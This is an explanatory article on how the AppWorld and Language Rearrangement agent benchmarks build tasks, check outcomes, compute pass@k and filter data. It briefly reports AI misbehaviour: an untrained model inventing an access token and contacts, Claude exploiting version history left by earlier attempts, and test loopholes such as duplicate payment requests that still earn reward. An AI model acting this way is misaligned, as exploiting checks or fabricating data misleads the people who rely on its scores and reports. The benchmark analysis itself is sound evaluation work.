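# Benchmarks of multi-step tool use and simulated household tasks: how AppWorld and Language Rearrangement are built, filtered and scored

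## How a multi-step task benchmark works

A multi-step task benchmark tests an AI system on jobs that take a chain of dependent actions in a simulated world, such as ordering a shirt from an online shop or carrying a screwdriver to the sofa. The system sees the result of each action before choosing the next, whereas in a question-and-answer test it replies only once. AppWorld, which Harsh Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, simulates everyday apps. Language Rearrangement, which researchers at Apple released in 2023, simulates a house and a robot. Researchers use both to compare AI systems and to train them.

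A multi-step task benchmark tests an agent, which consists of a language model (a program that has learned to predict text) and a harness (the software that feeds the model prompts, runs its commands and stores its memory). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a test of "an agent" always measures the harness and model together. The same model can therefore score differently with a different harness.

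An episode is one attempt at one task. It starts with a written instruction and a prepared state of the simulated world, and ends when the agent succeeds, fails or reaches a step limit. Each turn in an episode consists of one action by the agent and the environment's response. The agent usually sees only a small part of the world, called its observation, so it also uses turns to gather information.

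*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), an extension of AppWorld, describes shopping tasks such as buying a shirt of a given colour and size on a simulated Amazon. The agent acts by writing short pieces of Python code that call the app's interface. It might first print the shop's documentation, log in, and search for shirts. The observation is a list of products, none in the right size, so the agent requests the next page. It finds the shirt, puts it in the cart, places the order, and declares the task complete. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains agents on AppWorld, limits each episode to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of text and to 30 turns in training or 50 in testing. An agent that has not declared completion within these limits fails. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) allows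 only 16 turns on AppWorld's easier tasks. Experimenters choose this interaction budget, and it can determine whether a slow but correct agent passes.

The household example comes from Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023), who introduced Language Rearrangement in *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*. The instruction is a request for a tool to fix a loose screw in the sofa, and it does not mention a screwdriver. The agent goes to a brown table, then a dark one, then a blue one, where it picks up a screwdriver. It then goes to the sofa and puts the screwdriver down. Three of these six actions are spent searching. Each action is a high-level skill chosen from a menu of 70. When the agent chooses "pick up the screwdriver", the simulator immediately moves the object into the gripper, so the agent does not control the robot's joints. The agent can take up to 32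 actions and does not have to announce that it has finished.

Much of the difficulty comes from the number of steps. If a task needed 20 steps, and an agent got each one right 95% of the time with no way to repair a mistake, it would finish the task about 36% of the time. The odds are better in real episodes, where agents can often use error messages to correct their mistakes, but this calculation helps explain why agents that look reliable on single commands can still fail whole tasks.

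### Checking the result or checking the route

An outcome check is a program that evaluates an episode by the state of the simulated world, regardless of how the agent got there. For the shirt task, it checks whether the shop's database contains the right order, and for the screwdriver task, whether a screwdriver is on the sofa. The agent's own report doesn't determine the result. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent reports "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

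The older alternative is to compare the agent's actions with a reference sequence. If the reference is the six actions above, an agent that happened to try the blue table first would finish in four, and a strict comparison would mark it wrong. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) made the same objection for computer programs in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Very many different programs do the same thing, so similarity to a reference solution is a poor guide to correctness. They ran each program against tests instead. *DynSTEER* (2026) makes the same criticism of current methods that score an agent's whole route, most of which still rely on a single reference path.

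Outcome checks vary in strictness. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates customer service, requires the final database to be identical to one target database. A reference sequence of calls produces that target, as *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes, but only the sequence's end point counts. This works if the task has exactly one correct end state, which Yao and colleagues wrote their instructions to guarantee. AppWorld and Language Rearrangement use lists of conditions, which several different end states can satisfy. AppWorld's conditions also cover collateral damage, meaning changes that the task did not call for. A typical Language Rearrangement condition covers only the object and its destination, so an agent that moved an unrelated bowl along the way would normally still pass.

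A check of the final state does not measure how the agent got there. *A Matter of TASTE* lists efficiency and interaction quality among the things such a check misses. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it returns a customer's order without asking for the confirmation the shop's policy requires.

The checks can also be wrong. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 episodes from four tool-use benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict in 92 of them (18.5%). The benchmark with the most disagreement, at 30.5%, used a language model as judge. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the experts disagreed with the verdict in 11 of 112 episodes. The checker had failed eight good episodes and passed three bad ones. In one of the three, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent handed the customer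 over to a human without returning anything. The episode passed because the expected result was an unchanged database. Elsewhere, a difference in punctuation was enough to fail an episode.

The audit did not cover AppWorld or Language Rearrangement, so its percentages don't apply to them. But both kinds of error are possible whenever a program judges the results, and they can change scores substantially. Anthropic reports that one of its models first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, another agent benchmark, partly because the checker rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was a longer decimal. The model scored 95% on a corrected version of the benchmark with a less restrictive harness.

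### Success rate and pass@k

The basic score is the success rate, which is the share of episodes that pass the outcome check, averaged over tasks. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Careful researchers therefore run each task several times.

Repeated attempts allow a second measure. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds, and pass@1 is just the success rate. The obvious way to measure pass@4 is to run four attempts and see whether any of them worked, but that gives a bare yes or no for each task and a noisy average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues proposed running a larger number of attempts, n, counting the successes, c, and computing

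pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn at random from the n all failed.

Suppose an agent tries a task eight times and succeeds twice. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to draw four of the eight attempts, and C(6, 4) = 15 of those draws contain only the six failed attempts. The estimate of pass@4 for this task is therefore 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. Using the observed success rate of 25% instead gives 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 0.68. Chen, Tworek and colleagues show that this second method gives estimates that are too low on average. The benchmark's pass@k is the mean of the estimates for its tasks.

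Pass@k can distinguish between agents that have the same success rate. Suppose one agent solves every task a quarter of the time, and another always solves a quarter of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a success rate of 25%, but at k = 4 the first reaches 68% and the second is still at 25%. Researchers who want to know what training has added therefore often start from the pass@k of the base model, the model before that training, because it roughly shows which tasks the model could already solve at least occasionally.

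Pass@k is a generous measure. Chen, Tworek and colleagues describe it as the score of the best attempt, picked by an oracle who knows the tests. Each attempt in a simulator starts from a fresh copy of the world, but three failed attempts in a real shopping account might leave three wrong orders behind. For uses like customer service, Yao and colleagues instead proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. For the same eight attempts, pass@2 is about 0.46 and pass^2 is about 0.04.

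The formula also needs independent attempts, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, and an n reasonably large relative to k. Leftovers from earlier attempts can break this independence. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by previous attempts.

### Learning from attempts

An environment with an outcome check can be used for training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task, the check gives the result a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the actions in higher-reward attempts more likely. Nobody has to write down the correct actions. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) calls AppWorld a proving ground for this kind of training. The reward can be 1 for success and 0 for anything else, or it can include partial credit. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* uses the fraction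 of AppWorld's tests that pass as the reward during training, but requires all of them to pass in evaluation.

Many current training methods use rollout groups. The agent attempts the same task several times (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues used 8 attempts in AppWorld and 16 in Language Rearrangement), and the algorithm scores each attempt relative to the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the group.

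### Four things called filtering

Papers in this area often describe their tasks as filtered. "Filtered" can refer to any of four operations, which affect the meaning of a score in different ways.

A solvability filter removes impossible tasks without measuring any agent's ability. When a simulator scatters objects around a house, some roll off tables or end up out of reach. Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues gave a planner full information about each generated episode and dropped those for which it found no solution. Every AppWorld task comes with a solution program, which gives a similar assurance that the task can be done.

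Choosing a difficulty tier means keeping only the tasks that have one of the benchmark's own difficulty labels (easy, medium or hard). Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues used only the "Easy" tasks of AppWorld and only the "Hard" problems of a coding dataset. The labels don't depend on the model being tested, so anyone can repeat the selection.

A model-relative filter keeps or drops tasks according to how often a particular model solves them. For one analysis, the same study kept only the 144 hard coding problems that a small model, Qwen3-4B, had failed in all 256 attempts. For a phone-control benchmark, it removed some of the tasks that a larger model had never solved. A different model would have produced a different set of tasks. A task that a model never solved may still be within its ability, since a model with a 1% chance per attempt would fail 256 times in a row about 8% of the time. Filtering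 for hard tasks can also select broken ones. According to Anthropic's guide, when a frontier model never succeeds in many attempts, the task itself is most often at fault. To find such faults, Yao and colleagues ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks more than 40 times and rechecked those with little or no success for ambiguity.

The last operation happens during training. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards rollout groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, and samples more tasks until the batch is full. It calls this dynamic sampling. The discarded groups' tasks stay in the pool and may become useful as the model changes, but the filter can still strongly affect what the model learns from. With groups of eight attempts, a task that the model solves 2% of the time produces eight failures, and so no training signal, in about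 85% of groups. A task that it solves half the time produces no signal in under 1% of groups. For this reason, *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the method biases training towards tasks of medium difficulty.

Discarding groups does not change the test set. Applying difficulty tiers or model-relative filters to test tasks does change which tasks the average success rate covers, so a success rate on the easy tier is not comparable with one on the whole benchmark.

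### What "unseen" can mean

Most of these studies report results on an unseen split, a set of test tasks that differ from the training tasks in some stated way. The kind of difference matters a great deal. The examples below come from Language Rearrangement and AppWorld, and the information about AppWorld's apps comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025).

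| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The instance | The same request for a shirt in another colour, or the apple on another table |
| The place | A house with a different layout of kitchen and furniture |
| The tool | Simulated Amazon and Gmail, which no training task uses |
| The wording | "The round red fruit" for an apple |
| The kind of goal | Moving all the apples, after training with fixed numbers of objects |

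The categories overlap. Language Rearrangement has a test with objects, such as a mug and a wrench, that were left out of the simple fetch-and-place instructions in training. It classes this test as new behaviour, though it could equally be called a new instance. Another test replaces the object's name with a situation (the speaker is hungry for something sweet and healthy). Language Rearrangement counts this as a change in wording, but it seems to need some inference about the world too.

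A single test can also combine several kinds of novelty. All of Language Rearrangement's tests with new wordings or new goals take place in new houses, so the fair comparison is with the score on old instructions in new houses, not the score on the training set. "Unseen" also refers only to the training under study. A language model that has never operated the simulated Gmail has very probably been trained on a good deal of text about email, and a model trained on the household tasks had already learned that apples are round and red.

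## AppWorld: tasks across nine simulated apps

AppWorld simulates nine apps: Gmail, Amazon for shopping, Spotify for music, Venmo for payments between people, Splitwise for shared expenses, Todoist for to-do lists, SimpleNote for notes, a phone with contacts, text messages and alarms, and a file system. The agent operates them without a screen, through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are commands a program can call, such as logging in or sending a text message. *ProST* (Bijoy, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) gives the total as 457 APIs, or about 50 per app.

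The apps run on a database of 101 tables and about 370,000 rows. It contains the accounts of roughly 100 fictitious people, whose data connects across apps. For example, a user's phone contacts include relationships such as sibling or roommate, and the same people may have Venmo accounts, so a short request can require information from several apps. AppWorld's developers wrote 1,780 unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of behaviour) for the simulator itself. These cover 98% of its code, which makes it less likely that an agent fails because an app has a bug.

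Two helper apps support the agent. The api_docs app contains the API documentation. The supervisor app holds the personal information of the user the agent is working for, including passwords, addresses and payment cards.

The agent's Python code runs in a session that keeps variables between turns, so the agent can store a list of contacts and loop over it five turns later without fetching it again. The session provides only Python's standard library and disables functions that could affect the real computer. According to *ProST*, an average task involves 1.8 apps, 9.8 API calls and about 50 lines of code. Episodes usually take more turns than this suggests, probably because agents also spend turns reading documentation and fixing errors. In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 15.7 turns on AppWorld's normal test set.

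### One task, turn by turn

In one AppWorld task, the agent must text "Please get on venmo." to each of the user's parents and siblings who doesn't have a Venmo account. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* lists the steps taken by three versions of one model, Qwen2.5-32B. The first had no extra training, the second was trained to imitate successful runs by Claude, and the third was then also trained with reinforcement learning. Only the third succeeded, and the paper lists fourteen turns for its run.

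The successful agent started with the phone app's documentation, printing the list of APIs and then the specifications of those for contact relationships and login. This takes several turns, but guessing an API's name or arguments usually takes more. In some harnesses, a language model shortlists relevant APIs in a separate step. Levy, Shlomov and colleagues (2026), in *TabAgent*, found that one such call to GPT-5.4 took 7.5 seconds, and replaced the model with a small classifier trained on an agent's successful runs.

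Next, the agent fetched the user's passwords from the supervisor app and logged in to the phone. A login returns an access token, a string that the agent has to include in later calls. The untrained version tried three times to log in with invalid credentials, then made up an access token, and when that failed, it made up contacts too.

With a valid token, the third version looked up the contact relationships and collected the parents and siblings. Many AppWorld APIs return results in pages, so an agent has to keep requesting pages until it gets an empty one. Stopping early is a particularly bad mistake because it doesn't produce an error message. If a sibling is on the second page, an agent that reads only the first will leave that sibling out of its messages and fail the task.

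The agent then had to find out who already used Venmo. It read Venmo's documentation, logged in, searched for each relative and kept those with no account. The version trained only by imitation wrote a function called "get family members without venmo", but its listed steps don't include a Venmo login, so it probably had no sound basis for deciding who lacked an account. This run looked much tidier than the untrained model's, with few errors and only eight turns, but it failed too.

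Finally, the successful agent read the specification for sending texts and messaged each remaining person. On a second variant of the task, the untrained version kept defining and calling its message-sending function. An agent ends a task by calling the supervisor app's completion command. If the task asked a question, the agent includes the answer in the call, and it must be a bare name or number ("10", not "ten" or a sentence). An agent can also declare that it has failed.

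Bijoy and colleagues found a similar pattern across many tasks. After ordinary fine-tuning, their small models made more errors in the middle of a task than in its first part (usually logging in) or its last (declaring completion). Their method of collecting training data also gives a rough idea of how much of the difficulty is in planning. They had Llama-3.3-70B attempt each of 147 tasks 20 times, and 1,034 of the 2,940 attempts (35%) succeeded. They retried the 1,906 failures with plain-language instructions, and 1,396 succeeded. They retried the remaining 510 with the official solution as pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), and 414 succeeded.

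So an outline of what to do was enough to fix most of the failed attempts. This somewhat overstates the effect of the hints, since some second attempts would have succeeded without one. But 96 attempts failed even with the pseudocode, so carrying out a known plan is not trivial either.

### What the tests check

AppWorld's developers wrote a set of tests by hand for each task. The tests check the database after the episode, along with the agent's answer if there is one, and the agent passes only if every test passes. The route doesn't matter. In the Venmo task, for example, an agent could check the siblings before the parents, or look up every contact on Venmo and then select the relatives.

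*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes the tests for another task, in which the agent has to send Venmo payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. The official solution sends three requests. The task's four tests check the agent's answer, which tables changed, whether any existing payment request was edited or deleted, and whether the new requests match the expected people and amounts.

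These tests check that the agent made the requested change and caused no collateral damage. An agent that correctly sent all three requests to the coworkers but deleted an old request would fail.

To check the tests, Abrich introduced errors into the official solutions to 48 tasks. Some of the altered runs reported success without doing anything, and others left out the last change or wrote a wrong value. The tests rejected all 168 of these runs, as well as all 43 runs that correctly solved a slightly different task, such as one with another amount or recipient. The tests seem very good at detecting missing or incorrect work, at least for these tasks.

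Abrich checked for collateral damage by repeating the last change in each solution. In 11 of the 16 groups of tasks, the repetition added nothing to the database. For example, liking a song again doesn't create a second like. In the other five groups, the repetition did add something, and it failed the tests in three groups and passed in two.

The task about texting relatives is in one of the three groups where the tests caught the repeated action. Abrich's altered run sent the last message twice. Everyone who should have received the message did, as the user wanted, but the run still failed in all three variants of the task. This is strict for a text message, since most people would hardly mind a duplicate. The same strictness seems clearly right for another of the three groups, in which the repeated action was a Venmo payment.

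In the two groups where the tests accepted the repetition, they didn't count the new records. The payment-request tests put the requests into a table with one entry per recipient, so a second request to the same coworker adds no new entry, and a run that bills someone twice for dinner passes. In the other group, the agent adds songs to a queue, and the tests ignore duplicates in much the same way. Abrich added one line to each set of tests to count the new records, which was enough to reject the duplicates while still accepting the correct solutions.

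Real agents sometimes repeat payment requests. AppWorld's developers released 8,190 runs by the agents they tested in 2024. Abrich found 249 that created a payment request, and 29 of these made the same call twice. All 29 failed. Nine failed a test that required exactly one new request, and the other 20 failed only on other checks. So there is no evidence that this loophole has inflated any published test score, and the affected tasks are in the training and development sets, not the test sets. The loophole matters more for training, where an agent can get full reward for a run with a duplicate request.

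The audit gives little evidence of how common such gaps are. It covered 16 groups of tasks, none of them from the test sets, and Abrich planted only one kind of collateral damage, repetition. Another kind turned up by accident, when an agent that was supposed to add songs to the queue also started playing music and still passed. Even better tests of the database wouldn't catch an agent that reads more data than it needs, because reading normally leaves no trace there. An agent could print all of the user's passwords when it needed only one and still pass.

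### Scenarios and the two scores

AppWorld has 750 tasks in 250 scenarios. Each scenario has three variants of one task, with different simulated users and often different details. The second variant of the Venmo task, for example, concerns siblings and roommates instead of parents and siblings, and its message is worded slightly differently. Some variants have the same instruction and differ only in the user, and therefore in the data the agent finds.

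This structure gives two scores:

Task goal completion (TGC) = tasks that pass all their tests / all tasks

Scenario goal completion (SGC) = scenarios in which all three variants pass / all scenarios

Suppose an agent attempts two scenarios and solves all three variants of the first but only two of the three variants of the second. Its TGC is 5/6, or 83%, and its SGC is 1/2, or 50%. SGC can never be higher than TGC, because each completed scenario contributes three completed tasks.

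SGC is meant to reward consistency. An agent that reads only the first page of contacts may succeed for a user with few contacts and fail for one with many. It would get some credit in TGC but none in SGC. SGC resembles pass^3, except that each of the three attempts is at a different variant. A low SGC can therefore reflect either randomness in the agent or a method that works only for some users' data.

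If an agent had the same chance of success on every task, and the results were independent, its SGC would be roughly the cube of its TGC. Actual SGC scores are much higher. GPT-4o, tested in 2024, had a TGC of 48.8% on the normal test set and an SGC of 32.1%, compared with a cube of 11.6%. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, a trained 14-billion-parameter model reached a TGC of 86.9% and an SGC of 80.4%, compared with a cube of 65.6%. Successes cluster by scenario, as one would expect if the three variants need much the same procedure.

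An agent has an advantage if it can reuse work from one variant of a task on the next. In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, the agent saves the functions it writes and can reuse them within the same scenario. After solving the first variant of the Venmo task in fourteen turns, it solved the second by calling five saved functions, without reading any documentation. With saved functions, its TGC was 72.0% and its SGC was 60.7%. With an empty library for every task, the same model's TGC was almost unchanged at 71.4%, but its SGC fell to 54.8%.

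Building such an agent is reasonable, since a real assistant would also get similar requests repeatedly. But its SGC isn't directly comparable with that of an agent that starts each variant from scratch. *Explore More, Drift Less* reports 98.2% on both measures for a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but marks these results as not comparable with the usual ones because the system works on a scenario's tasks jointly and debugs its solutions during the test.

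### Splits and difficulty tiers

The 750 tasks are split into four sets, and all variants of a scenario are in the same set. The scenario counts below are the task counts divided by three.

| Set | Tasks as originally reported | Scenarios | Tasks that later users found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 105 | 35 | 90 |
| Development | 60 | 20 | 57 or 60 |
| Test-Normal | 168 | 56 | 168 |
| Test-Challenge | 417 | 139 | 417 |

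Researchers typically train on the training set and use the development set to choose between versions of the model. Test-Normal uses the same apps as the training tasks. Test-Challenge is harder, and its tasks also require apps that don't appear in training.

The training set that researchers can download is smaller than the 105 tasks originally reported. Bijoy and colleagues, one of whom also worked on AppWorld, found 90 training tasks and 57 development tasks when they loaded the data. Abrich also counts 90 training tasks, in 30 scenarios. *Explore More, Drift Less* gives 90 training tasks and 60 development tasks, for a total of 735 including the test sets. The 15 missing training tasks correspond to five scenarios, and the three disputed development tasks to one. This doesn't affect the test sets or what a test score means. But papers that repeat the figure of 105 probably trained on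 90 tasks or fewer, so a difference in the reported figures doesn't by itself indicate different training conditions.

Each task also has a difficulty tier from 1 (easiest) to 3 (hardest). Among the tasks that Abrich examined, adding songs to the Spotify queue is in tier 1 and requesting money for the work dinner is in tier 3. In the dinner task, the agent has to find out who was there, what each person owes and who has already paid before it can request any money. These two examples suggest that higher tiers involve more steps and more information to combine, but they are not enough to establish the rule that AppWorld's designers used.

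Results in *Explore More, Drift Less* provide better evidence that the labels track real difficulty. During training, the model began solving tier 1 and tier 2 tasks on every attempt well before it did so for tier 3. Giving the trained model more turns and a longer context also helped most on tier 3, and the easier tiers had little room left for improvement.

Of the 30 scenarios in the released training set, 24 are in tiers 1 and 2. The other six, with 18 tasks in total, are in tier 3, the hardest, so a researcher who drops that tier loses a fifth of the training tasks.

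### What the simulation leaves out

Current models do well on AppWorld. *When Should Agents Think?* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 91% success rate for GPT-5.5. How far this result applies to real assistants depends partly on how AppWorld differs from real apps.

AppWorld's interfaces stay the same, whereas real services rename fields, change formats and retire commands. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of an agent that computes statistics from a company's logs every day and starts to fail the day after an update renames a field. AppWorld agents have some protection against such changes, because they read the documentation during each episode instead of relying on memory. But the instructions tell them to treat that documentation as authoritative, and real documentation is often out of date. An AppWorld score doesn't measure whether an agent would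 notice outdated documentation.

AppWorld also has no user who answers questions. Under the instructions in *ProST*, the agent must make every decision itself and not ask for clarification or confirmation. The instructions also define some ambiguous terms, so "yesterday" means midnight to midnight in a single time zone and "my friends" means people in the phone's contacts. This makes automatic scoring much easier, since each request has a definite correct result. But an agent can't earn credit for checking before it sends money, which a real user might well want. AppWorld-UL adds a simulated user.

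Finally, nothing an agent does in AppWorld has lasting consequences. TGC counts a mistaken payment as one failed task, the same as a wrong answer about a playlist. An agent that fails 9% of tasks by giving up would get the same score as one that fails 9% by paying the wrong people, although the first is far safer. The agent also has access to all of the user's passwords from the start. A cautious user of a real assistant would probably restrict that access, so the assistant would have to work within limits that AppWorld's tasks don't impose.

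## Language Rearrangement: how household tasks are generated and scored

AppWorld has only 750 tasks, partly because its developers wrote the tests for each one by hand. Language Rearrangement has 150,000 training instructions and 1,000 test instructions, each with its own outcome check. Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues produced them with a program that fills in the blanks in 282 instruction templates. In a typical template, the agent must put an object on a table, clear a kind of object off a counter, or swap two objects. A few are simpler, such as closing an open fridge.

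### Building an episode

Each template has three parts. The first is a goal condition, a logical formula with blanks. The template for moving an object has this one:

∃x: is_type(x, OBJECT) and on_top(x, RECEPTACLE)

The symbol ∃ means "there is". A receptacle is a piece of furniture or an appliance that can hold objects, such as a table, a sink or a fridge. The formula is true if an object of the right type is on the right receptacle.

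The second part limits what can fill the blanks. OBJECT has to be something the robot can pick up, and RECEPTACLE has to be a receptacle, which rules out goals such as putting a fridge on an apple. The types form a hierarchy in which an apple is also a fruit, so a goal can refer to a whole category.

The third part is a list of eleven wordings with the same blanks, such as "Move an OBJECT to the RECEPTACLE". All eleven share one goal condition, so adding a wording doesn't require another check.

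To create an episode, the program picks a template at random and fills its blanks at random. If it draws "apple" and "fridge", the instruction might be "Put an apple in the fridge", and the goal becomes

∃x: is_type(x, apple) and on_top(x, fridge)

The name on_top suits a table better than a fridge, where it presumably has to cover being inside.

The goal above is met if any apple is in the fridge. AI Habitat's documentation page for its goal-checking code, *PddlDomain class*, lists one function that expands expressions like "there is" and "for all", and another that checks the result against the simulator's state. In a house with two apples, the goal expands to "apple 1 is in the fridge or apple 2 is in the fridge". For the instruction "Put all the apples in the fridge", the two conditions are joined by "and" instead.

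The goal covers only the apple's final position, so an agent that leaves the fridge door open passes. Instructions with an "if" are stricter, because the agent has to move one of two objects, depending on whether the fridge is open, and leave the other where it is.

Next, the program picks a house that contains every receptacle in the instruction. The houses are all versions of a single apartment, taken from a set of 3D models described in *Habitat 2.0* (Szot, Clegg and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the simulator. An artist designed five basic furniture arrangements for the apartment, and each has 20 variations, which might swap two similar tables or exchange a sofa for two chairs. Including the originals, there are 105 layouts. A "new house" therefore has the kitchen and furniture in new places but the same walls and floor.

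Finally, the program puts the apple and some other objects in random places around the house. The saved episode consists of the house, the position of everything in it, the goal and the instruction. The robot's starting position isn't saved, and the simulator chooses a new one for every attempt.

Language Rearrangement generates many instructions from a few templates. The template for moving an object combines 29 kinds of object, ten receptacles and eleven wordings, which gives 29 × 10 × 11 = 3,190 instructions. A version that also names the object's starting receptacle gives nine times as many, or 28,710. Language Rearrangement has almost 19 times as many instructions as ALFRED, an older household benchmark, but many of them differ only in a noun.

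### What the planner guarantees

The solvability filter removes episodes that are impossible, for example because an object fell to the floor. Its planner has the position of every object and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. It uses STRIPS, a method from 1971 that describes each action by the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. If the goal is to move an apple from the left counter to a closed fridge, the plan needs five steps: go to the counter, pick up the apple, go to the fridge, open it, and put the apple in.

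If the planner times out or its plan has more than 32 steps, the generator drops the episode as unsolvable. An agent with full information could therefore finish every remaining episode within the 32 steps the real agent gets.

The real agent also has to search. The prompt that Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues wrote for untrained language models lists ten places to look, including two drawers and a fridge that may need opening. Searching them all takes up to 13 steps. To move three objects, an agent that searches the house once and remembers what it saw needs about 13 steps for the search and four for each object, or 25 in total. An agent that forgets what it saw and searches again for each object could need 42 steps, which exceeds the step limit. So the filter doesn't guarantee that an agent with a poor memory can finish, and the step limit partly tests memory.

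It is also unclear whether the guarantee covers the test sets. Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues write that they check each generated episode, but mention removing unsolvable ones only from the training set.

The filter probably removes some long tasks that are possible, because the planner has more sequences to search when a task needs more steps and can time out before it finds a solution. The 32-step limit probably removes few, because a house has no more than five objects, according to the same prompt, and a planner with full information can usually move one in four or five steps.

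*PARTNR* (2024), a later benchmark of household tasks, gives a clearer example of this kind of bias. A language model wrote its tasks freely, and the developers then used a simulator to remove the impossible ones, such as clearing dishes from the living room of a house that has none. They found that this tended to make the instructions less diverse and edited tasks by hand to restore some variety. Language Rearrangement should lose less variety at this stage, because its templates mention only supported actions and the generator picks a house to suit the instruction. But its instructions are less varied from the start, because the templates limit what they can be about.

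An agent trained on filtered episodes also never gets an impossible request. If someone asks a real household robot for an apple and there are none, the robot should look in the sensible places and then report that it found none. Language Rearrangement gives no credit for this. The filter also doesn't check whether a request is sensible, so a request to put a hammer in the fridge can pass, just as one to put an apple there can.

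### What the agent sees and does

The simulated robot is a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm and a suction gripper. Its head camera produces colour images of 256 by 256 pixels. It also senses its joint positions, whether it is holding something, and how far it has moved since the start. It has no map of the house and no list of where things are.

Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues trained an agent called LLaRP for these tasks. They left its language model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-7B, unchanged and trained only two small modules, one that converts camera images into input for the language model and one that converts the model's output into a choice of action. LLaRP uses only the camera and the instruction, not the other sensors. At each turn, it receives all the images from the episode so far, so it can in principle return to a pear it saw ten turns earlier. In a later text-only version,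 Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues replaced the images with a sentence listing the objects on the receptacle the robot is facing, if that receptacle is within 1.5 metres.

The agent chooses from the same 70 high-level skills at every turn. There are five types, and the simulator carries out a skill only if certain conditions hold:

| Skill | When it is valid |
|---|---|
| Navigate to a receptacle | Whenever the receptacle is in the house |
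| Pick up an object | The robot is close to it and holding nothing, and the object isn't inside a closed receptacle |
| Place the held object on a receptacle | The robot is close to the receptacle and holding an object |
| Open a receptacle | The robot is close to it, and it is closed |
| Close a receptacle | The robot is close to it, and it is open |

Most of the 70 skills are invalid at any given moment. The benchmark uses 34 kinds of object, including five reserved for testing on new objects, so probably about half the skills are for picking up a particular kind of object. The house contains at most five objects, so nearly all of these skills refer to something that isn't there.

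In Language Rearrangement, the agent can navigate only to receptacles, not to objects, so it has to go from one piece of furniture to the next until the object it needs appears in the camera image. *EmbodiedBench* (2025), which built its EB-Habitat tasks from Language Rearrangement, contrasts this with ALFRED, where an agent can navigate directly to any object.

A valid skill takes effect instantly, as in the screwdriver example. Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues chose this design because such a task can take tens of thousands of motor-control steps, which makes learning very hard. With ready-made skills, it takes at most 32 decisions.

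The design also makes very long training practical. LLaRP trained at 700 to 800 steps per second on a machine with eight GPUs, so its 200 million training steps would take about three days.

### Rewards during training

A reward for success alone would give an untrained agent very little to learn from, because it would almost never succeed by chance. Language Rearrangement therefore gives partial credit in training. The reward at each step is

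r = 10 (if the goal is now true) + 5 (if the agent has reached a subgoal) − 0.1 (if the action was invalid) − 0.01

While checking whether an episode is solvable, the planner computes the best sequence of actions. The generator then extracts the necessary intermediate results from that sequence as subgoals. In the apple and fridge example, the subgoals are picking up the apple and, if the fridge is closed, opening it.

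In the following example, the agent looks in one wrong place and makes one invalid attempt to pick up the apple.

| Turn | Action | Result | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Navigate to the brown table | No apple there | −0.01 |
| 2 | Pick up the apple | Invalid | −0.11 |
| 3 | Navigate to the left counter | The apple is there | −0.01 |
| 4 | Pick up the apple | Subgoal | 4.99 |
| 5 | Navigate to the fridge | | −0.01 |
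| 6 | Open the fridge | Subgoal | 4.99 |
| 7 | Place the apple in the fridge | Goal | 9.99 |

The total is 10 + 2 × 5 − 0.1 − 7 × 0.01 = 19.83. The planner's five-step route would have earned 19.95, so the detour and the mistake lowered the reward by only 0.12. An agent that opened the fridge and picked up the apple, but wandered around until the step limit, would get about 9.7. An agent therefore gains far more from finishing the task than from finishing it fast, although the training method also gives less weight to later rewards, which adds some pressure to be quick.

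Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues explain that training the agent to copy the best actions found by the planner wouldn't work, because the planner is an "impossibly good" expert. It goes straight to the left counter because it has the apple's coordinates. An agent that copied it would learn to go straight to some piece of furniture, with no way of telling which one, and would see no examples of searching. Rewards for subgoals avoid this problem because they don't depend on the agent's route. The agent gets its 5 points for picking up the apple no matter how many tables it visited first.

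### Two lenient rules

The first lenient rule is that an invalid action leaves the environment unchanged and doesn't end the episode. An agent that tries to pick up an apple that isn't there loses a turn and, during training, a tenth of a point.

An agent could therefore find the apple without using the camera, by going to each of the ten places, opening it if necessary, and trying to pick up the apple. In the worst case this would take 23 steps, plus two to deliver the apple, which is within the limit of 32. Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues tested a version of ChatGPT that worked somewhat like this. It received no images, only a written message when an action failed, and it solved 22% of the test tasks without any training on them. So success in Language Rearrangement isn't always evidence that the agent recognised the object by sight.

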